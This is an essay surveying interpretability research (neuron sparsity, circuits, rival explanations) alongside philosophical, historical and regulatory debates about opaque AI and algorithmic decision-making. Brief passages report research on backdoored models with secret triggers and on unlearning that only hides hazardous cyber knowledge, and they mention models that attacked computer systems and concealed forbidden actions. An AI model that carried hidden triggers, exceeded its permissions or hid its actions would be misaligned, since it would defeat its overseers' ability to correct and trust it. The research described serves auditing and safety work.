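According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. About three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements that at least partly address his first criticism. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its neurons into groups called experts. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a part called the router selects a few experts.

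They first tested how many neurons the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss in predicting the next token rose by 2.9%. For a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, a loss of 3 bits, this rise would lower the probability to about 1/8.5. The change is small on average, but an average can hide large errors on a few rare inputs.

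They then traced which parts of the model make each neuron fire and which parts use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were still polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's output token by token. When Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and substituted these estimates for its output, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair, though only where the neuron was firing strongly. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. I find this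 last test the most impressive, because a vague or wrong description would probably fail it.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the model that reads the description is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also 4,995 where it doesn't. That accuracy is good enough to show that the description is about the right subject, but a monitoring system that relied on it would raise far too many false alarms.

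Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached a similar view of neurons by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, which connects the otherwise unrelated questions: one concerns the password cracker John the Ripper, and the other the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on when it fires, doesn't mention "John".

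Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

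### From named neurons to an explained behaviour

Researchers may know what each neuron in a network responds to and still not know why the network behaves as it does. To explain a behaviour, they have to show which neurons produce it and how those neurons work together. Arora and colleagues did this for some simple behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers.

One task was to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They scored the model by how much it preferred the right verb, picked a small set of neurons as the proposed circuit, and replaced the output of every other neuron with its average. The circuit's faithfulness is then:

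faithfulness = (score with circuit only − score with no neurons) / (score of full model − score with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the full model scores 5, the model with no neurons scores 1 and the circuit scores 4.6, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also disabled only the circuit, to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder.

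They then looked at how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. Interventions on five of the six groups changed its top answer. For most of 50 such questions, turning one neuron up or down could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

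This is a real explanation of a behaviour. The model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and people can interfere with either step. Anthropic researchers had earlier found matching groups in a different model with a different method, so the groups are less likely to be an accident of the technique. But the readable account covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons the method picked out, and those neurons were chosen partly because they were readable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an account of Anthropic's research with learned features, estimated that understanding one circuit takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

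Larger models make this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

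| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, a person reading 238 words a minute would need 200 hours to read the descriptions for a single token. Most questions don't require reading them all. The choice between "is" and "are" took about 200 neurons, because the researchers asked about one contrast and ignored everything else the model was predicting. The study measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether each is readable, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's claim. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90%.

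Work by inneratom-ai somewhat weakens Goodfire's own sparsity result. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the Qwen model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. With all active neurons ranked together, though, 12% were enough. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons.

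According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both figures can be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main job he can name, while Hilton refers to the workings of the whole model. A model with 459,000 neurons has about 100 billion pairs of neurons that might interact, and a list of neurons leaves out the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. But nobody has an agreed way to count "inner workings", so Hilton's number is better read as a strong opinion than as a measurement.

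Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agrees that some readers have made too much of his claims and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That is a large concession, because if important concepts exist only in combinations, researchers could name every neuron correctly and still miss them.

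### When thousands of explanations fit

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that A or B is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests would reveal which method the network used.

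The researchers first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. Each part could be interpreted consistently in about 536 ways on average, with every neuron standing for a logical step, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in all. They then took two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for neurons that behave like the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the method predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

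The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first type rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond the fourth made no clear difference.

Some of this is less alarming than it looks, because a part of a network that could compute XOR alone isn't necessarily the part that does so when the whole network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between explanations that give the same outputs as the model, which they call behaviourally faithful, and those whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer, which they call explanatorily faithful. They argue that only one ideal explanation meets the second standard. But the 159 matches passed a test of intermediate steps, so current methods don't single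 out that explanation even if it exists.

Whether this matters depends on what people want the explanation for. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations agree on them. A language model has practically unlimited inputs, so two explanations could agree on every prompt the researchers tried but predict different outputs for a new one. Méloux and colleagues accept that tiny networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

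### Predicting what a model will do

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that early researchers in the field hoped to predict harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it in practice, including in models that nobody had built yet. The neuron studies fall well short of this. Tigges and colleagues can predict when a neuron will fire on new text, and Arora and colleagues can predict roughly what happens when they suppress a group of neurons, but neither result is enough to predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

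The closest results come from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared models' neurons before and after further training that gave the models hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so developers should be aware that it might come back. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search.

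Two leading laboratories have moved away from the goal of complete understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Neither change is evidence that full understanding is impossible.

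All the 2026 neuron studies of language models described here used open weights, including those from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Switching off a neuron requires access to the weights, and Shone and Dunlap's audit required the weights of two versions of the same model. Open weights also let inneratom-ai check Goodfire's sparsity result on the same model and publish a correction within three weeks. Outsiders can't do any of this with the closed models that Hilton had in mind. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the methods would carry over to closed models, but only the companies that own those models can test this.

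## Philosophical and historical readings of the black box

Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that produce a given output. Philosophers, historians and anthropologists have asked whether finding those parts would amount to understanding the system, and whether the difficulty is unique to machines. Some of them read texts closely, including the metaphors. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* argues that the phrase "black box" makes people picture an algorithm as a sealed object with its politics hidden inside. Historians compare today's complaints with what engineers said decades ago, philosophers check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and anthropologists watch engineers at work. These methods can't reveal what a particular neuron does, but they can show that a claim about it rests on a muddled idea of explanation,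 or that people made the same claim about software that didn't use neural networks.

### Demichelis's argument from language

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that people can interpret learned systems but never fully explain them, meaning with an explanation as free of ambiguity as mathematics. Existing tools don't offer that. LIME, for example, deletes words from a text or hides parts of an image, records how the model's output changes, and reports which pieces mattered most. Its developers acknowledge that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

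Demichelis compares such a description to the map in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which is useless because it is as large as the empire it depicts. A useful explanation has to leave something out. Suzuki and Wang reached a similar conclusion mathematically. The reply to both is that an explanation can omit most of a system and still be right about the part someone needs to understand.

His more original argument is about what words refer to. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position, and the linguist has no shared language to ask in. Demichelis thinks a network in training is in the same situation. If every photograph labelled "wolf" has snow in it, the network may attach the label to the snow. The engineers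 then have the linguist's problem too, because they have to work out what the network's "wolf" refers to.

Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that the meaning of a word lies in its use, and that no set of rules fixes that use in advance. Suppose someone writes a rule that a cat is small and furry, with pointed ears. A reader still has to know what counts as small or pointed. Another rule could settle that, but its words would need interpreting too, and so on without end. In practice, people learn the word from examples and corrections, and carry on using it as others do.

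Demichelis points out that developers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write down rules for recognising a cat. They showed the network examples instead, so they shouldn't expect to find those rules inside it. He concludes that it is vain to hope for complete transparency, and that people will only get partial interpretations.

The wolf case supports this less than it seems to, because researchers can settle it. They can hide the snow, or show the network a husky on a snowy hill, and see whether the label changes. The linguist could likewise point at a rabbit's ears alone. Quine's own examples were harder, because an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so pointing can't separate the two meanings. But if two readings of "wolf" fit exactly the same possible pictures, they predict the same labels, and someone who only wants to know when the network will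 go wrong doesn't have to choose between them. The choice may still matter to someone who wants to modify the network. In the tiny XOR network, rival explanations predicted the same outputs for all four inputs but described different internal steps.

Wittgenstein's regress also doesn't establish Demichelis's conclusion. It gives good reason to think that no list of criteria in ordinary words will ever capture how a network applies "cat", but it doesn't rule out an account of what happens inside the network when it does so. Arora and colleagues found neurons that a language model uses to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, without needing a rule for the correct use of "Texas". Demichelis comes close to accepting this. He separates the questions of which inputs mattered, how the calculation runs, and how the system applies a word, and he grants that someone could see the whole calculation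 and still not comprehend it. The argument from Wittgenstein mainly concerns the last of these questions.

### Whether people are any less opaque

The argument applies to people as well as machines, and Demichelis doesn't intend it to distinguish between them. He writes that "our use of language is a black box", though he denies that this makes brains and networks alike. A loan officer also learned to recognize risky borrowers partly from examples, and couldn't state a complete rule for doing so. So the argument, if it is sound, gives no reason to prefer the officer to the network.

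People can at least be asked for their reasons, but their answers may not be faithful. An essay in Eurozine on the history of the black box gives the example of a bookseller who will happily explain a recommendation, though how the explanation relates to what actually prompted it remains obscure. The essay also describes a program that identifies birds in photographs and adds a reason, for instance that a bird must be a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow and has a black patch on its cheek. But one system names the bird, and another then supplies a suitable description.

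In one respect, networks are easier to study than people. Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes Roland Memisevic, a scientist at a deep-learning company, who points out that researchers can record and measure every detail of an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain. Memisevic adds that how so many neurons interact is still hard to understand. A loan officer has a different advantage. Once she has given a reason, her manager can hold her to it in the next case, whether or not it was her real reason in the last one.

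Demichelis worries about how people might use his conclusion. He warns that very theoretical discussions often conceal "bad faith, laziness, or even complicity", and says a liberal society can't accept a failure to try when these systems discriminate against people who already suffer injustice. A bank, for example, could tell the refused applicant that, according to the best philosophy of language, no rule lies behind her refusal. But she wants to know which of her twenty answers counted against her, and nothing in Quine or Wittgenstein prevents the bank from finding out. Demichelis also recommends asking who gains from a system, which is useful when secrecy is a business strategy.

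### Opening the machine

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, took the opposite view in 1976. In a passage that Sudmann quotes, they deny that machines or programs are black boxes, because people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside". Anyone with the file can open a trained network too, but nobody designed its weights, so looking inside won't reveal a designer's plan for them.

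They may still find something. In 2015, Google engineers introduced DeepDream, a program that keeps a trained network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts a picture so that the network responds to it more strongly as, say, a dog. Sudmann thinks the results show that the technology isn't entirely mysterious, since the program exaggerates familiar visual features, but also that it may rely on parts of an image that people ignore. Work of this kind revealed one of Demichelis's own examples, a network whose pictures of dumbbells included a human arm because somebody was always holding the dumbbells in the training photographs. People solved this gavagai problem by looking at the pictures.

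Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, doubts that opening the black box will always reveal something that can be explained in human terms. A person might recognise a handwritten zero as an upright oval, while a network learns to recognise it from complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, building up features that no programmer would or could have chosen. Fazi calls these abstractions incommensurable with human ones, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. Fazi argues that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, which people and computers don't have. Researchers in explainable AI try to translate the machine's abstractions into human terms, but they may find none that can be translated.

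Fazi borrows the word "incommensurable" from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied it to successive scientific theories. Kuhn distinguished translation from interpretation. He held that a term from an old theory may have no equivalent in a new one, but that a historian can still learn what it meant. Fazi keeps this distinction, which makes the position more moderate than some of its phrasing suggests. The position also fits one of the better experiments on the subject, in which chess grandmasters picked up ideas from AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without any verbal explanation.

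The premise about shared experience is harder to accept. Biologists can explain how a bat finds a moth by its echo without knowing what echolocation is like for the bat. The example of the zero doesn't establish much either, because human vision also starts from patterns of light and dark, and what matters is what happens after that. Interpretability researchers have since found many neurons in the later stages of networks that they can describe in ordinary words, along with some they can't. Researchers therefore need to investigate case by case how much of a network is alien in Fazi's sense. The answer may differ between a Go program that trained only against itself and a language model that learned from human writing.

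Donald Davidson raised a more general difficulty for claims of this type. He argued that if we could translate nothing a creature expressed, we would have no grounds for thinking it had concepts. Shane Denson applied this criticism to Fazi's later work on language models. Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that such models construct "a representational world within" and don't refer to the world outside. That may be so, but researchers can still compare the internal world with ours, as they did when they found a representation of Texas in a model.

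### Programs their own authors could not follow

The Eurozine essay collects evidence that people were complaining about incomprehensible software long before many writers began to blame it on machine learning. In 1987, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a conversation between the computer scientists Klaus Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum. The moderator, Michael Haller, remarked that even the programmers who had written complex operations often could not understand them, so they fell back on the "black box" model and only checked which results followed from which data. Haefner agreed, saying that more and more systems were too complicated for anyone to get a proper picture of them and that a computer with unpredictable inner workings was dangerous.

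The essay suggests that Haller probably got the idea from Weizenbaum, who said much the same to another magazine that year, using the example of Globus. This was a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, which he thought nobody could ever properly comprehend. By 2013, an average iPhone app was about five times as long. Weizenbaum had already devoted a chapter of a 1976 book to incomprehensible programs. Teams built large systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. Marvin Minsky had written in 1967 that it made little sense to say a program does only what its programmer told it to, since "there isn't any one programmer".

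This refutes the idea that programmers understood their systems until neural networks came along, but it doesn't show that the problem has stayed the same. Somebody wrote every line of Globus for a reason, but Weizenbaum said the history of those reasons was "no longer available". Better records and lower staff turnover would have helped him. They wouldn't help the bank's engineer much, because even with a complete record of the training run, the only reason for a particular weight would be that it reduced the loss. Weizenbaum's kind of opacity comes from how organisations work, rather than from secrecy or a limit of mathematics, and modern AI companies, with their large teams and rapid releases, presumably have plenty of it as well.

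In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that people might eventually comprehend any machine they could build, but that their understanding might come long after it was of any use. This applies to both kinds of system. His example was a draughts program that learned from experience and could beat its programmer, so learned systems were part of this discussion almost from the start. An explanation that takes a research team two years is almost useless to the refused applicant. Wiener's worry is harder to dismiss than the impossibility proofs because it doesn't depend on opacity in principle.

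Ordinary software arguably creates a greater inequality of knowledge than trained models do, because its developers can read the code and outsiders mostly can't. The meaning of a trained model's weights is obscure to the data scientists too. Their advantage over outsiders is knowing how they collected the data, which type of model they chose and how they set it up, and a law could make them publish all of that. For the bank's network, such a document might run to a few pages.

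This is a good argument for disclosure, but equal ignorance doesn't help the applicant much. The equality also may not last, because as methods for interpreting neurons improve, a company that keeps its weights private can use those methods on its own model and outsiders can't.

Engineers have long known how to manage programs they can't fully understand. The Eurozine essay describes aircraft controls that run on several computers, with software from separate teams, so that two matching results can overrule a third. The essay argues that we shouldn't hold software to stricter standards than other things we use without fully understanding them, such as anaesthetics. But it finds the comparison less reassuring for decisions about individuals. A plane crash is obvious to everyone, and passengers can switch airlines, whereas people with a bad credit rating are harmed separately, may not realise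 that the same fault affected others, and can't take their business elsewhere.

### Brad and the one true algorithm

The writers discussed so far mostly assume that the box contains something definite. Seaver (2018) questions this in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, drawing on fieldwork among engineers who build music recommenders. One of them, Brad, worked on software that produces an endless playlist from a song or an artist. He tested it by listening, adjusted the importance of popularity or tempo, tried again, and asked a teammate to listen. Then the rest of the team tried it, followed by the whole company and small groups of users. If anyone disliked the results, the settings might be changed again.

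Seaver concludes that an algorithm of this sort is an arrangement of code and people that keeps changing, rather than a self-contained technical object: "press on any algorithmic decision and you will find many human ones". In 2015, the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both of them Black, as gorillas. A Google manager replied within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later report in *Wired*, engineers had stopped the system from applying the names of most non-human primates. Nobody could learn from the model's weights why the testers had missed the problem or why the company chose such a crude solution.

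Bucher (2018), in *Neither Black nor Box*, likewise treats algorithms as multiple and variable, and suggests that they matter only in particular settings. If this is right, a regulator who demands "the algorithm" may receive one version of one component, which may be out of date before she reads it. Secrecy also matters somewhat less than people assume. In an interview with Jerzak (2023), Seaver said that researchers can learn a good deal about how people across an industry think without access to any one company, as long as they don't assume that everything useful is secret.

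Seaver's evidence is strongest for systems that engineers adjust all the time. It is weaker for a loan network whose developers froze the weights, or for an open-weight model, where everyone who downloads the file gets the same model. inneratom-ai could correct Goodfire's figures because both had studied the same model. The presence of people also doesn't make a system less opaque. Brad still tested the system as a black box, by changing a setting and listening to what came out.

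*Political sense-making* goes further and calls it a category mistake to look for political meaning in the code. It compares this to the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Uber drivers, for instance, have developed tactics for exploiting surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. A person can read all the code and not know what is at stake for the drivers, but some facts about how a system works internally have obvious political meaning. If a loan model penalises applicants for a foreign birthplace, the people it affects would want to know, and they can't always work it out from their own experience.

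### What would count as understanding

In *The Explainability Turn* (2023), the humanities scholar David Berry studies the demand for explanations, which grew after the European Union adopted its data protection law in 2016. He notes that "explanation" can mean the act of explaining something to someone, or a product, a piece of information that exists regardless of who gives it. Berry thinks the law chiefly concerns the product, which encourages designers to look for explanations that are "sufficient to provide legal cover". Describing a system by its supposed goals may also produce a metaphor that nobody can test, though such descriptions are tempting because they sound familiar and satisfying.

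In *Explanatory publics* (2021), Berry argues for a social right to explanation, so that people can require those who run learned systems to justify them. Berry hopes that asking for explanations will strengthen people's capacity to reason and to challenge decisions. Berry describes the discussion as largely speculative, and experiments are needed to test whether explanations have this effect.

An interpretability researcher means something narrower by understanding. Rabiza describes the approach as identifying the mechanisms that drive a system's decisions. The researcher has understood a behaviour if she can name the parts responsible, say what each contributes and predict what will happen when she changes one. If the prediction fails, her explanation was wrong, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Demichelis observes that the developers of LIME and SHAP, a similar tool, relied on people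 to judge whether their explanations were intelligible, and holds that a person's own sense of having understood is the only possible evidence of understanding. That sense is a poor test of what a network computes, as the Kentucky warbler shows, but some such test is unavoidable if the aim is for a particular person to understand.

In the Google Photos case, the researcher would ask which features led the system to apply the label. Seaver would ask who tested the system and what they failed to anticipate. Berry would ask whether Alciné could have demanded an answer if his complaint hadn't attracted attention. Answering one of these questions correctly doesn't answer the others.

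The two sides are closer than their vocabularies suggest on the value of manipulating a model to understand it. Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, argues that explanations alone don't produce understanding, and that scientists who use language models to read and review literature should be able to probe and manipulate how the models process a text. Arora and colleagues did roughly this when they turned the Texas neurons down and watched the answer change. They could do it because they had the model's weights and the training to use them, but most of the scientists Benabdallah has in mind have neither.

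## Arguments that opacity is chosen by those who build and use systems

The company that owns a model decides whether outsiders can study its weights. Some writers argue that owners and users control much more than access, because they also choose what kind of model to use, what to record about it and whether to use it at all. On this view, a bank that says nobody can understand its loan model is describing the result of its own decisions.

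### Kroll's fallacy of inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly beyond understanding. People build or operate software for a purpose, and before they use it they have to decide that it is good enough for that purpose. Others can ask for their reasons, and good reasons will already explain a lot about the system. If they have no good reasons, Kroll blames the people who deployed the system rather than its complexity.

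Kroll uses terms from logic to describe two ways of understanding a system. You can define the even numbers from 2 to 8 by giving a rule or by listing 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding is like knowing the rule. It means knowing what the designers wanted, how they tried to achieve it and which alternatives they rejected. Extensional understanding is like having the list, and comes from measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects on people. Someone could ask who decided that the bank's loan network should predict defaults, and then compare its scores with what borrowers did, without knowing what neuron 62 is for.

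Kroll accepts that the people who need design records often can't get them and have to rely on measurement instead. Measurement can show that a system is harming people, but not always how.

One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit, so Kroll thinks a competent reviewer should reject the model however strong the correlation is. The reviewer can easily spot the problem if clothing is a listed input. If the input is a photograph, the network may rely on clothing even if no one planned it, and the reviewer will need to run experiments or examine the network's internals to find out.

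Kroll says an organisation makes a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", when it applies machine learning to whatever data it has without deciding what the result should capture. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. Like people who build learned systems, doctors can't foresee every outcome, but the law still holds them to a standard of care. Aircraft engineers start from properties that must always hold, such as a pilot's control always moving the right part of the wing, and write a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a comparable standard would require of people who build learned systems. Until someone does, it will be hard to say who has committed malpractice.

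The claim that no system is *wholly* inscrutable is true but rather weak, because it is compatible with the technical thesis. An engineer may know why a bank bought a network and still be unable to explain its scores. Kroll thinks regulators seldom need that kind of explanation, and he also rejects an individual right to explanation. An applicant refused by the bank may well disagree with him about which questions matter.

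### Models without a single purpose

Kroll's argument assumes that somebody had a particular use in mind. That is true of a network that assesses loans. But a chatbot company trains one model that people use to write poems, check contracts and ask about symptoms, and no specification covers all of these uses.

The argument still holds for an organisation that gives such a model a definite task. A bank that wants a chatbot to summarise loan files can test it on several hundred files and count the mistakes. If it doesn't, the charge of malpractice seems fair. However, the bank doesn't have the developer's design records, and the developer hasn't seen the bank's files, so neither has both kinds of understanding.

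The argument is harder to apply to the developer. Taken literally, it implies that a company offering a model for any purpose has judged it fit for any purpose, which no set of tests could establish. The company might reply that it has only judged the model useful overall and has blocked the most dangerous uses. Kroll says designers can review and constrain behaviour even when they can't foresee it in detail. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible, but it doesn't mean they understand what the model will do when given a new request.

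### Secrecy in finance and government

The law professor Frank Pasquale made an influential case against commercial secrecy in *The Black Box Society: The Secret Algorithms That Control Money and Information* (2015). Cofone and Strandburg draw on the book and on his earlier article with Danielle Citron about credit scoring. Citron and Pasquale argued that secret scores make it hard for people who have been wronged to press their case. They didn't trust companies to regulate themselves, because a company's job is to process data efficiently, not to be fair. They wanted the US Federal Trade Commission to have access to scoring systems, with regular audits. Pasquale also saw little evidence that companies would innovate less if they couldn't keep such systems secret.

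A search company has a good reason to hide its ranking rules from spammers, but the same secrecy prevents everyone else from checking whether it ranks its own services above a competitor's.

Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020), writing for the Polish digital-rights foundation Panoptykon, argue that neither technical nor proprietary opacity is "entirely inevitable". They point out that many systems notorious for bias used simple methods, such as regression or decision trees, which experts can read. Journalists and other commentators call these systems "black boxes" too, which gives their owners an undeserved excuse.

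Their clearest example of secrecy is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to develop an automated lie detector for the European Union's borders. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents including the project's ethics assessment, and the authorities refused, saying they were commercial information. Nobody had offered a technical reason why outsiders couldn't inspect the software, and the complexity of a neural network doesn't make an ethics report hard to read.

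Foryciarz and colleagues illustrate technical opacity with a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It favoured healthier White patients over Black patients with greater medical needs. The designers had treated high medical costs as a sign of high need, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients. Someone who knew about that choice could have predicted the problem without looking inside the model. Researchers actually found it by measuring the results, which supports Kroll's view that design records and measurement are both necessary.

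Foryciarz and colleagues conclude that the public mostly needs to know the choices, assumptions and trade-offs behind a system. They suspect that some organisations choose an opaque model because it sounds advanced, saves work or helps them avoid scrutiny. They do not report how often this happens, and it would be hard to find out, since few organisations would admit to avoiding scrutiny.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

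In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, because users can't tell which explanations are wrong. Rudin wants people to use models that are interpretable from the start, meaning designers have restricted their form so that people can follow them.

One such model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer found these rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

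share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is how much accuracy the designer would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01, a list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong, and a list of ten gets 30% wrong. The short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the computer picks the lower-scoring short list. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but for the Florida data it took less than a minute.

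Simple models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If a model needs 130 entries and clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A judge who can read the model can also see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for that.

Rudin thinks interpretable models remain rare partly because companies can't charge much for three rules that fit on a card. A company that sells a complicated score also doesn't suffer when a mistake in it keeps someone in prison. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, though she concedes that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This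 version seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence needed to judge whether a black box is worthwhile.

### How much accuracy interpretable models cost

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her own formula lets a designer trade one for the other, but she says the loss in practice is usually small for structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as income or age). When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods applied to the same data differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data, which was easier with a readable model.

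Evidence from other researchers mostly supports her claim about tabular data. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison of simple and complex models on nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of them, a simple model could replace a complex one with no loss of accuracy. For the other 30 or so it couldn't, so a bank can't assume that a simple model would be as accurate on its own data.

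Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), found that the answer also depends on how people measure accuracy. They trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured how often the models were right about the quarter they ranked highest.

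| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Students, top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, top quarter | 85% | 78% |

If assessors inspect 250 houses, the difference in the last row means about 17 more correct choices, which overall accuracy alone would not have shown.

Bell and colleagues also surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Participants were no better at predicting an interpretable model's output, or at naming its most important feature, than they were with a black box, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many assumed that the feature at the top of a decision tree must be the most important, but it often isn't.

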